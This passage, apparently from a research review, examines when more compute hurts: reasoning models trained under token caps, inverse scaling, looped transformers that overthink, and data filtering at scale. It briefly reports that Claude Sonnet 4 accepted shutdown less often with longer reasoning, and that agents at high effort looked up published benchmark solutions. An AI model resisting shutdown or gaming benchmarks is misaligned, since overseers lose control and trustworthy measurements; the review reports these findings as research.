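| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The trained model never does worse with a larger budget, so it passes the self-comparison. It fails only the comparison with a rival, which here is its own earlier version. The trained model does better than that version at 8,000 tokens but worse at 32,000, the same reversal as with the quick and thorough delivery methods.

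The effect also appeared outside mathematics training, when Zavidnyi and colleagues trained each model once on 104 kinds of automatically generated reasoning puzzles. On AIME, Qwen went from 31.1 points ahead at its 4,000-token cap to 25.0 points behind at 64,000 tokens. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap and still ended up 10.6 points behind.

### Forcing the model to continue

The simplest explanation is that training taught the model to stop too early. If so, making it continue should restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues took finished answers from the Qwen model with the 4,000-token cap, deleted the final answer and the marker that ended the trace, added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They did this up to four times per answer.

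With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model used about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, and its accuracy did not change. It gained 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench (programming problems). With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the same treatment lowered its AIME score by 36.1 points because the additional reasoning left many answers unfinished.

Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop early. The test does show that a little more checking would not have corrected the wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about much longer reasoning, because the model still wrote only about 7,600 tokens per problem, compared with 27,300 for the base model, and the test doesn't show how well it would do at that length.

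They also cut off the base model's reasoning and made it answer at once. With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, this raised its accuracy on the science questions from 4% to 60%, so it often had a good answer but had not yet written it down. On AIME, accuracy rose only from 0.6% to 9.4%, far less than the 35 points that training added. Training had therefore taught the model to solve competition problems in fewer tokens, as well as to finish in time.

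Telling a model its budget did not help much. When the prompt gave the base model a budget of 4,000 tokens, its average AIME answer shortened only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400. Zavidnyi and colleagues then trained a version whose prompt always stated the 4,000-token cap. When they removed that statement and made 64,000 tokens available, this version still averaged 5,600 tokens and scored 52%, compared with 76% for the base model. Every training prompt had stated the same budget, so the model could not learn that the number mattered.

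### Which part of the training is responsible

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, using Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 8,000 tokens. They also tried fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. The table gives accuracy on AIME.

| Training | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
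| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Unfinished attempts ignored | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished attempts made to answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| No advantage for short attempts | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Weak anchoring to the base model | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Strong anchoring to the base model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
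| Fine-tuning on naturally short traces | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on cut traces | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The large differences between these scores are informative, but the small ones may be noise. Each version had only one training run, and most of the scores have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points.

The difficulty of the training problems mattered a lot. With an 8,000-token limit, the base model failed to finish 24% of its attempts at the easier problems, 79% at the standard ones and 99% at the harder ones. Training on the easier problems therefore penalized long reasoning less often, and the model trained on them kept most of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens. It also learned much less about how to answer within 8,000 tokens.

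The treatment of unfinished attempts mattered even more. Leaving them out of the training calculation meant they were no longer punished directly, but the model still learned only from attempts that finished in time, and it kept little of the base model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Adding a penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap made this loss of accuracy worse. When the training program instead ended the reasoning in each unfinished attempt and allowed up to 120 more tokens for an answer, the loss almost disappeared, but so did the gain at 8,000 tokens. The evaluation didn't give unfinished attempts this extra chance to answer, so this version might do better at 8,000 tokens in a system that always asks for an answer at the limit.

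The standard form of GRPO has a known length bias. It averages over the tokens in each attempt, which reinforces short correct attempts more strongly and penalises long wrong ones less. Removing this bias changed almost nothing, so it was not the cause here.

Anchoring adds a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the base model's. With a strong penalty, the model kept its accuracy at 70.1% with 64,000 tokens but lost 18 points at 8,000. No version kept both the full gain at the cap and the base model's accuracy at 64,000.

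The two fine-tuning runs show that the effect does not require reinforcement learning. Both trained on correct answers with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. One run used traces that the model had finished by itself. For the other, Zavidnyi and colleagues cut longer traces at 4,096 tokens, asked for an answer and kept the correct ones. At 64,000 tokens, training on the naturally short traces did no harm, while training on the cut ones lowered accuracy by 38 points.

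They attribute this difference to whether the reasoning ended naturally. The problems in the two sets probably also differed in difficulty, because a model tends to finish easy problems sooner. A model trained on naturally short traces learns to be brief on problems that need little work, while one trained on cut traces learns to stop partway through problems that seemed to need more.

All these results come from small models trained with GRPO or simple fine-tuning, so they don't show how much larger commercial models lose. Developers have also proposed training methods to extend the range of usable budgets. Some newer models have a reasoning-effort setting that lets users choose how much the model reasons. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that training with such a setting may reduce the problem, since the model can learn that different budgets call for different answers.

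### Where shorter answers cost little

On science and coding questions, the same Qwen models lost much less. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the version with the 8,000-token cap trailed its base model by 2.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench. Its answers averaged 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200 on the science questions, and 8,300 instead of 38,300 on the coding questions. The version with the 4,000-token cap lost about 9 points on each. Nemotron gained 1 to 4 points on the science questions after training on mathematics.

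An operator who pays for every token may accept a loss of 2 points to save more than half the cost. But the coding result is less impressive than it looks, because the base model failed to finish 45% of its programming attempts even with 64,000 tokens. Making it answer when it ran out of tokens raised its accuracy from 44% to 54%, well above the trained model's score.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) shortened a model's reasoning more gently. Lorup had Qwen3.5-9B make four attempts at each of several thousand problems, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and trained it on the two shortest correct attempts that finished naturally. A small share of the training examples were instead answers the model worked out after reading its four attempts. After two rounds, the new model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with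 82.2% before this training.

Lorup then let every unfinished attempt continue to 80,000 tokens. On a set of 1,276 hard problems, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer than the original model (95% interval: 1 to 49). Fifteen of the 25 were among the 279 competition problems. This kind of training also seems to reduce the benefit of long reasoning, by about 2 points on the hard set and 5 on competition mathematics, compared with 13 to 30 points on AIME in the models trained with GRPO and a cap.

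### Larger budgets help, but longer traces are less often right

In Lorup's measurements, Qwen3.5-9B did better when it was allowed more tokens, even though its longer traces were correct less often than its shorter ones.

A chart of accuracy against length can make long reasoning look harmful when it is necessary, because difficult problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Suppose a model spends about 3,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 95% right, but spends 30,000 on each hard problem and gets 40% right. If the operator lowers the limit to 10,000 tokens, the model finishes none of the hard problems and its accuracy on them falls to zero.

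Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this confound. Lorup looked at 387 pairs of attempts in which Qwen3.5-9B solved a problem once and failed once. The shorter attempt was correct in 60% of pairs (interval 54% to 65%). On an easier set of problems the figure was 54%, which is compatible with chance.

Even this comparison can't show that length causes errors. A model that makes an early mistake may reach a contradiction and write a long trace trying to resolve it, and shortening the trace would not remove the mistake. The reliable test is to change the budget and compare results on the same problems. In that test, Qwen3.5-9B got 32 more correct answers on the hard set when 213 unfinished attempts could continue from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens.

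*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also adjusted for difficulty, by measuring each answer's length relative to the correct answers to the same question. In three Qwen3 models, length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model almost always or almost never solved. On questions it solved 25% to 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for answers of about the average correct length and lower for shorter or longer ones. Some of this peak may come from the method, because correct answers tend to cluster around their own average. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for longer reasoning during training, it wrote more, but late in training much of the added text seemed to be repetition.

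Much of a reasoning trace may contribute nothing to the answer. Lorup interrupted each trace every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer. On the hard set, 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking tokens came after its forced answers had settled on the final one. That point can be identified only after the trace ends. A program that stopped the model as soon as three answers in a row agreed would have saved over half the tokens but lost 9.2 points of accuracy, because the model sometimes revises an answer it has repeated several times.

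*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports a similar experiment on six open models. Averaged over several benchmarks, their accuracy at the end of the trace was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the highest accuracy measured along the way, although most later steps changed nothing. That peak is likely overstated, as a winning score in best-of-N is, so the real decline is probably smaller.

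### Inverse scaling in older models

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning can harm performance is in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025). They looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer, which they call inverse scaling, and tested nine models that are now more than a year old.

In the simplest task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits they have. The answer is always 2, but the question also contains irrelevant Python code or statements about probabilities. In a second task, the model predicts students' grades from facts such as study time, sleep and stress. A third uses logic puzzles in which the model must work out from a list of clues who has which property.

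The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. The controlled setup asked the model for more or less reasoning, for example by naming a number of tokens. The natural setup gave no instruction about length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. A model may still write more on attempts where it has become confused.

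The setups sometimes gave different results, as we'd expect from this confound. On the counting task with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but asking it for more reasoning caused no comparable decline. On the logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini did better overall when asked to reason more, but among their natural answers, the longer ones were correct less often.

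Claude Opus 4's results on the counting task are stronger evidence of harm because its accuracy fell in absolute terms, unlike the budget internalization in Qwen. The model was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractions and about 80% with the Python code. In its traces, the model often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

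On the task of predicting students' grades, more reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to rely less on study time, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of students with their grades largely corrected this. With more reasoning, the model could develop a plausible but wrong theory, and with the examples, it could check that theory against data.

OpenAI's o3, by contrast, stayed stable on the counting task with mathematical distractions and improved with more reasoning when the distractions were Python code. None of the models got worse with more reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Gema and colleagues built most of their tasks to expose particular faults, so the results show that such declines can occur but not how common they are in ordinary use.

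The models also answered questions about safety. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to accept being switched off in 60% of its answers when it reasoned little and 47% when it reasoned a lot. The rate for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's barely changed. The amount of reasoning had no clear effect on answers to most of the other safety questions.

### Newer evidence

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, extended the work on distractions to 11 existing benchmarks, again with models from 2025. They added irrelevant documents, old conversations or misleading text written to resemble the question. Longer traces were less accurate on every benchmark with these additions, but results were mixed without them. Like the natural setup, this study compares traces of different lengths, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of confusion.

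In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) avoided that difficulty by changing the instructions given to models that answer questions about images. Asking Qwen3-VL-4B to think step by step raised its accuracy on logic problems from 41% to 58% but lowered it from 72% to 70% on questions that mainly required looking at a scene. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 70% to 48% on the scene questions when asked to refine its answer repeatedly. Sammani and colleagues found that the model's attention to the image fades as it writes, so later reasoning relies more on its own earlier text. A model that keeps reasoning then has little new evidence for correcting a mistake.

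More recent models also differ in how they respond to more reasoning. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of images from inside a physical apparatus and asked which hidden controls someone had operated. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. On *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but several other models did not.

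Extra reasoning sometimes helps very little. On the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to very high effort increased its cost nearly a hundredfold and its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 did no better with 31 times the spending. The models had trouble extracting the relevant details from the image, and more reasoning did not fix this.

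In the broadest comparison, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort levels on mathematics, science and coding-agent tasks. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6-sol's total fell from 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort to 73 at the next level up, because it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort.

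That is weak evidence of a decline. If the two settings were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as five to eight more than half the time. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. Part of the apparent benefit of high effort also came from agents looking up the published solution more often on one coding benchmark.

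The evidence that higher effort wasted money was clearer than the evidence that it harmed results. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at very high effort.

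## What happens when a network repeats its steps more often than in training?

A network that repeats its steps more often than in training can solve harder problems, but beyond some number of repeats its answers usually get worse. The networks in this section, like the maze network described earlier, use extra compute by running the same layers again before they answer, whereas reasoning models use it by writing more tokens.

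### Looped networks

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer has its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so adding layers adds parameters. A looped transformer instead applies one block of layers repeatedly, feeding the output of each pass into the next. An operator can therefore run more loops after training without adding parameters.

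In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra loops let a model follow longer chains of facts. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono, which takes two steps. The researchers trained small models on invented facts about 200 entities and introduced longer chains as the models mastered shorter ones. A model trained with 8 loops learned chains of up to 16 steps. It struggled with longer chains when it ran for 8 loops, but with more loops it could follow chains of up to 24 steps. Only models trained with more than four loops benefited from extra loops. Geiping and co-authors reported in 2025 that extra loops also improve looped language models.

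In 2022, Bansal and co-authors described networks that solved harder problems by iterating for longer but got worse when they iterated too long, a failure they called overthinking. Kohli and colleagues also saw this decline when they measured how far the correct answer's score was above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This lead grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank, for both short and long chains. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to produce a wrong answer.

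### A task where the decline can be calculated

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explained the rise and fall mathematically for one simple task. The network receives a set of points, some joined by links, and must decide for every pair whether a path connects them.

The input is a table with one row per point, and each row can be read as one step of a random walk from that point. The walker stays put with a probability of at least one half and otherwise moves to a neighbouring point. Each loop cubes the table, which triples the number of steps it describes, so the walk covers 3 steps after one loop, 9 after two and 3^*t* after *t*. A walk can cross at most one link per step, so each loop also triples the distance over which the network can detect a connection.

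After enough steps, the walker is equally likely to be at any point in its own connected group, and it never reaches another group. The training target is the table for this final state. After *K* loops, the walk is only 3^*K* steps long and has not quite settled, so some error remains.

Training reduces that error by blending the walk with a uniform table, in which every pair of points has the same value whether or not they are connected. This weakens the true pattern a little but reduces the leftover error by more. The best share for the walk is 1/(1 + δ/κ), where δ is the average squared error left after 3^*K* steps and κ is the average number of separate groups in the training graphs, minus one. If δ/κ is 0.05, the best blend is about 95% walk and 5% uniform table, and its squared error is about 5% lower than the pure walk's.

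A pure walk would be the right rule for any number of loops. Training rejects it because the blend does slightly better after exactly *K*. Every loop uses the same parameters, though, so every extra loop adds more of the uniform table. After *T* loops the walk's share has shrunk to

(1 + δ/κ)^(−(3^*T* − 1)/(3^*K* − 1)).

The exponent roughly triples with each extra loop. Because the uniform table gives unconnected pairs a positive value, their scores rise until the network predicts connections that do not exist.

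### How many loops are safe?

The network declares two points connected if their score exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues prove that a fully trained network makes no false connections as long as the number of loops stays below

*T*_max = log₃[1 + (3^*K* − 1)/log(1 + δ/κ) · log(1 + τ*N*/((1 − τ)*s*))].

Here *K* is the number of loops in training, *N* is the number of points and *s* is the size of the largest connected group in the graph being tested. As before, δ measures the error left after training and κ the average number of extra groups. Logarithms are natural except log₃, which is base 3.

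For a network trained with 3 loops and tested on 32 points in two groups of 16, with a threshold of 0.5, 3^*K* − 1 is 26 and the last logarithm is log 3, or about 1.10. If δ/κ is 1, the limit is log₃(1 + 26/0.693 × 1.10), or about 3.4 loops, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one extra loop. If δ/κ is 0.05, the limit is about 5.8 loops, which allows two extra. Once δ/κ is small, each further loop requires it to fall by about another two-thirds.

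The table follows the case where δ/κ is 0.05. The last column assumes that the walk has spread evenly within each group.

| Loops | Steps in the walk | Share of the uniform table | Score of an unconnected pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 81 | 14% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 243 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 6 | 729 | 74% | 0.59 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 98% | 0.97 |

At six loops, the score of an unconnected pair passes the threshold of 0.5, and the network wrongly joins the two groups.

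The number of loops also has a lower limit, because the walk needs time to spread. If each group is a line of 16 points, its ends are 15 links apart. Three loops are enough to reach from one end to the other, but the signal is then too faint to pass the threshold. The guarantee for these lines starts at about 5.5 loops and the upper limit is 5.8, so no whole number of loops is guaranteed to work.

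Easier training examples widen this window. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on lines of only four points, for which δ/κ is about 0.0002. Their formulas imply that 6 to 10 loops should work on the lines of 16 points. In their experiment, the network found every connection after six loops but failed with too few or too many.

The result depends on how many training loops the network has relative to the difficulty of its training examples. In a larger experiment with 8,192 points, a network trained with five loops on lines of 13 points could solve lines of up to 1,000 points. Another trained with five loops on lines of 56 points could solve only lines of up to 31, shorter than those it had trained on. Five loops were too few for the longer lines, so training left a large error and therefore a strong bias. A network trained with eight loops on the same lines of 56 solved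 lines of 4,096 points, the longest tested. Yang and colleagues used the test results to choose the best number of loops for each network, so an operator without the answers might do worse.

Training with more loops is harder, so it is not always practical. From one set of starting weights, networks with up to four loops trained successfully, but those with six or eight barely improved with the same compute. Initializing the weights closer to a pure walk largely removed this problem.

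The guaranteed window is conservative, since networks also succeeded on random graphs with loop counts outside it. The setting is much simpler than a real language model. The network lacks several parts of an ordinary transformer, and the theorem assumes ideal training from symmetrical starting weights, so the theorem's exact limits apply only to this task. The decline outside the tuning budget may have a more general cause, because training at a single number of loops rewards whatever works best at that number.

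### Looped language models

In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They had found that ordinary looped models became hard to train as the number of loops rose. An ordinary model with 318 million parameters averaged 41.7% on five standard tests when trained with 3 loops, 37.3% with 6 and 24.9% with 9. In their new design, the Fully Looped Transformer, every layer, not just the first, can use the previous loop's output. Its average rose slightly, from 41.5% with 3 loops to 42.9% with 6 and 43.4% with 9.

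These figures compare separately trained models, each tested at its own number of loops. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of changing that number after training by running four trained models with 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops. On all three measures of quality, each model did best with the number it had been trained with. A model trained with 9 loops did much worse with 12. A model trained with 6 loops did worse with 9 and partly recovered with 12, but did not match its result with 6.

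The new design therefore allowed training with more loops, but adding loops after training was still unsafe. There was only one model for each number of training loops, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The result doesn't contradict the gains Geiping and co-authors found, because they varied the number of loops during training and Fu and colleagues did not.

### Why longer problems go wrong

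An operator usually adds loops to solve longer problems, but the network can fail on these even when the number of loops is suitable. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside small looped networks that followed chains of facts. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 12 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

One network kept its intermediate answer in a fixed place and updated it with each loop. On 30-token inputs, it performed only 5.5% of the updates correctly between steps 12 and 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced its internal state before an update with the state from a 20-token version of the same problem, the share of correct updates rose to 83.6%. The network could still apply the update rule, but its internal state had deteriorated.

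A second network passed its intermediate answers along the input from one position to the next. It could use an answer well as the starting point for the next step when the answer had just been computed, but hardly at all after some further loops. A measure of how well it carried out the next step fell from 0.65 to 0.04, even though Liang and colleagues could still read the correct answer from the network's state in 97% of cases. Finding the right intermediate answer inside a network is therefore not enough to show that more loops will help.

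Neither network was good at correcting its own mistakes, so small error rates added up. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no error is corrected, a chain of 30 steps succeeds 74% of the time and a chain of 100 steps 37%. Liang and colleagues found that the risk per step also grew with length, which makes success fall even faster.

### Re-injecting the input

To counter overthinking, Bansal and colleagues fed the original input back into the network at every loop, so that it always had access to the problem. Re-injecting the input also made training much more stable in Fu and colleagues' language models. When trained with 9 loops, their ordinary looped design averaged 42.7% with re-injection and 24.9% without it.

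Re-injection has been less successful at making extra loops safe. Kohli and colleagues found that it did not fix overthinking on their chains of facts. Re-injection feeds the question into the network again, but it does not remove errors that have already built up in the state.

### Varying the number of loops in training

Training with a varying number of loops, unlike training with a fixed number, requires a network to be right at several different moments.

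*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on four tasks: adding binary numbers, a bracket problem, listing the distinct symbols in a sequence, and copying a sequence. The networks were trained on inputs shorter than 20 and tested on lengths from 20 to 60. Some always used 20 loops, some used a number of loops equal to the input's length, and some used that length plus or minus a random number of up to five. All of them re-injected the input.

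The table gives average accuracy on the longer inputs when each network used its own rule for how many loops to run. The last column shows results for a method that learns when to stop.

| Task | Always 20 | Equal to length | Length ± 5 | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.8% | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Brackets | 51.8% | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| Distinct symbols | 24.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
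| Copying | 33.0% | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

Randomly varying the number of loops beat both fixed rules on every task. Much of the benefit came from making the exact number of loops less important. On the bracket problem, networks that matched loops to length scored 34.2%, but would have scored 66.6% if the best number of loops for each input had been chosen using the correct answers. With random variation, the difference was under 3 points.

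Random variation also made training more predictable. Networks trained the same way from different random starts often did equally well on short inputs but very differently on long ones, and random variation reduced these differences on all four tasks. But on addition, a range of ±10 gave lower accuracy than ±5, though it was still stable.

Kohli and colleagues also trained models with a random number of loops, between 2 and 8, for each batch. In these models, the correct answer's lead still shrank after its peak, but much more slowly than in models trained with a fixed number of loops. Running more than about 15 loops brought no further improvement on longer chains.

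### Learning when to stop

A network can also avoid harmful loops by stopping before it reaches them. Kuo and colleagues tested a method in which a small added component rates each possible stopping point. During training, the component picks a stopping point at random, favouring those it rates highly, and receives a larger reward when the network's error at that point is smaller. The network therefore still trains with a varying number of loops. In use, the network stops at the highest-rated point.

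Learned stopping had the highest accuracy on three of the four tasks. On copying, it did worse than random variation, even though its results hardly differed between training runs. Training reliably produced a method that worked poorly on long inputs. Consistent results across runs are therefore weak evidence that a network will work well with a larger compute budget.

Kohli and colleagues used a simpler rule that needs no training. An earlier version of the rule stops when another loop barely changes the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. They found that this often stopped too early, because the probabilities could stay almost the same while the model was still unsure. Their rule also requires most of the probability to be on a few answers. With this rule, the model used more loops for longer chains and gave better results overall.

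A good stopping rule keeps a network from losing an answer it has already found. It can't help if the network never reaches the answer, and like the outdated delivery planner, it may leave much of a larger budget unused.

### Pulling the state towards a fixed point

Extra loops would do no harm if the network's state stopped changing once it had found the answer. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) describes two methods that push networks towards such a state, called a fixed point. STARS adds a term to the training objective, while Fixed-Point Reasoners scale down the part of the state that carries over from one loop to the next.

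A network can settle on a wrong answer, so an operator who sees that its output has stopped changing still has to check whether the output is correct. As the connectivity network of Yang and colleagues runs more loops, its state gets closer to a fixed point, a uniform table that wrongly shows every pair of points as connected. A pure walk would also settle, but on the correct groups.

### When the state has to keep changing

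For some tasks, a fixed point is the wrong goal. If a network simulates the weather and each loop represents an hour, the network has failed if its state stops changing. Kavuncu and Hafez studied such a task, using Rule 30, a simple program that updates a row of on/off cells. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, but the patterns are chaotic, so a single wrong cell soon causes errors across the rest of the row.

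The networks were trained to predict rows of 64 cells up to 12 steps ahead, with one loop per step, and then run for 60 steps. The table shows how long each design stayed accurate, over five training runs.

| Design | Last step with at least 95% of rows fully correct | Rows fully correct at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain looped network | 18 to 31 | 0% |
| Input re-injected | 19 to 25 | 0% |
| 90% of the state kept per loop | 60 | 99.6% |
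| Fixed-Point Reasoner scaling | 60 | almost 100% |
| Gated memory (LSTM-UT) | 60 | 99.7% |

Re-injecting the input did not help, probably because the next row depends on the current row, not the one the network started from. The plain network carries its whole state into the next loop and adds an update to it. When Kavuncu and Hafez multiplied the carried state by 0.9 before adding the update, the network stayed accurate for all 60 steps in every run, with no additional parameters.

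The multiplication makes old errors fade. An error that the network neither corrects nor amplifies shrinks by 10% per loop, so it halves in about seven loops. Kavuncu and Hafez measured a halving time of six loops, compared with 39 for the plain network. The correct part of the state does not fade, because each loop recomputes it. Scaling from the Fixed-Point Reasoners works here for the same reason, although its inventors designed it for networks whose state settles. The task requires errors to shrink while the state keeps changing.

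This remedy can make a network worse at remembering. In a second experiment, the networks ran Rule 30 for up to 20 steps and then had to recall an earlier row. The plain network recalled 54% of rows exactly. Keeping 90% of the state made no difference, but keeping only 50% lowered recall to 45%, as useful information faded along with the errors. LSTM-UT, which learns what to keep and discard at each loop, recalled 68% and was the only design among the best at both tasks.

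Whether the fix works also depends on the rest of the network. In a design that already used learned gates to control its updates, the same decay factor of 0.9 gave accurate results at step 60 in only two of five runs. All of these networks were small, and Rule 30 has no randomness or hidden information, so it is unclear how well a fixed decay would work in a simulator of the real world.

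## Do recipes tuned on small training runs misfire on large ones?

Recipes tuned on small training runs are often poorly suited to large ones, but they usually waste compute rather than make the model worse. The clearest exception is training that repeats a limited amount of text many times, where standard settings can make a model worse as its compute budget grows.

### Why developers tune on small runs

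A developer can't afford to train a large model dozens of times to find the best learning rate or selection of data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice at AI companies. A data team trains a small model on each candidate dataset, with the same settings every time, and recommends the one that gives the best result. Another team then tunes the settings for the full-size model.

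Small runs can be misleading even before anyone scales up. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The looser version gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. They suggest training small models with a very low learning rate. When they did this, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset.

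A run can be small because the model is small or because training is short. A recipe that still works when model size changes may fail when training length changes, and vice versa.

### Strict filters and repeated examples

Developers filter web data because much of it is junk. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested how the best filter depends on the length of training. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. LAION's popular filter keeps the roughly 10% of pairs (12.8 million) that an earlier model scores as the closest matches.

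They measured compute in samples, counting a pair again each time the model trains on it. With 12.8 million filtered pairs, the model trains on each pair 2.5 times in a run of 32 million samples and 50 times in a run of 640 million.

| Samples in the run | Views of each filtered pair | Average views of each unfiltered pair |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 128 million | 10 | 1 |
| 450 million | 35 | 3.5 |
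| 640 million | 50 | 5 |

At 128 million samples, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. The gain shrank with more samples, and beyond about 450 million the unfiltered pool gave better results.

To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues modelled the error after *n* fresh samples as

error = *a* × *n*^*b* + *d*,

where *d* is the error that no amount of data removes and *b* is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. They ranked the pairs by quality and estimated *b* at −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. Doubling the number of fresh samples therefore removes about 12% of the reducible error with the best tenth, but only 7% with the fourth-best. They assumed that repetition shrinks *b* towards zero at a steady rate. By their estimate, after four passes the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was when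 new.

The share of data worth keeping therefore grows with the length of the run. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, they estimated that developers should keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer ones. These thresholds are specific to this pool, since data from a larger pool would take longer to lose its value through repetition.

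With the strict filter, accuracy levelled off on long training runs, so the extra compute did little harm. A looser filter would have made better use of that compute.

### Filtering text for language models

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found a similar reversal in language models. They compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The unfiltered sample produced the worst models when they were trained with little compute, but the best models at the largest compute budget.

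Model size mattered too, so repetition alone doesn't explain this result. The unfiltered sample overtook all five filters in models with at least 330 million parameters. In a model with 15 million, even after 100 billion tokens of training, it seemed unlikely ever to overtake four of them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn from poor text without confusing it with good text, while a small one can't. To test this, they added documents with randomly shuffled words. The additions hurt the smallest model, but after enough training most of them improved the model with 330 million parameters, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

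Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they predict that leaving a pool of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered could become the best choice at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is far beyond the budgets in most filtering research. One of the larger runs in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a ten-millionth as many. There, choosing text that resembled a varied set of tests raised average accuracy on ten other tests from 63.3% to 65.0%. The filter kept about 2.4 trillion tokens and the run used 1.4 trillion, so the model didn't need to repeat any. A strict filter is still a good choice when it leaves enough text for the whole run.

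### Regularisation when data runs out

Mohri and colleagues also had to adjust the recipe's regularisation before they could repeat text so often. A model that sees the same text many times may overfit, meaning it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Regularisation is any method that discourages overfitting. The most common kind in language models is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step.

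*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared runs that trained on the same number of tokens but had different amounts of unique data. Models that made a single pass over 96 billion tokens learned faster without weight decay, while weight decay improved the final results of models that made 96 passes over one billion tokens. Total compute was about the same, so the change came from the ratio of compute to data.

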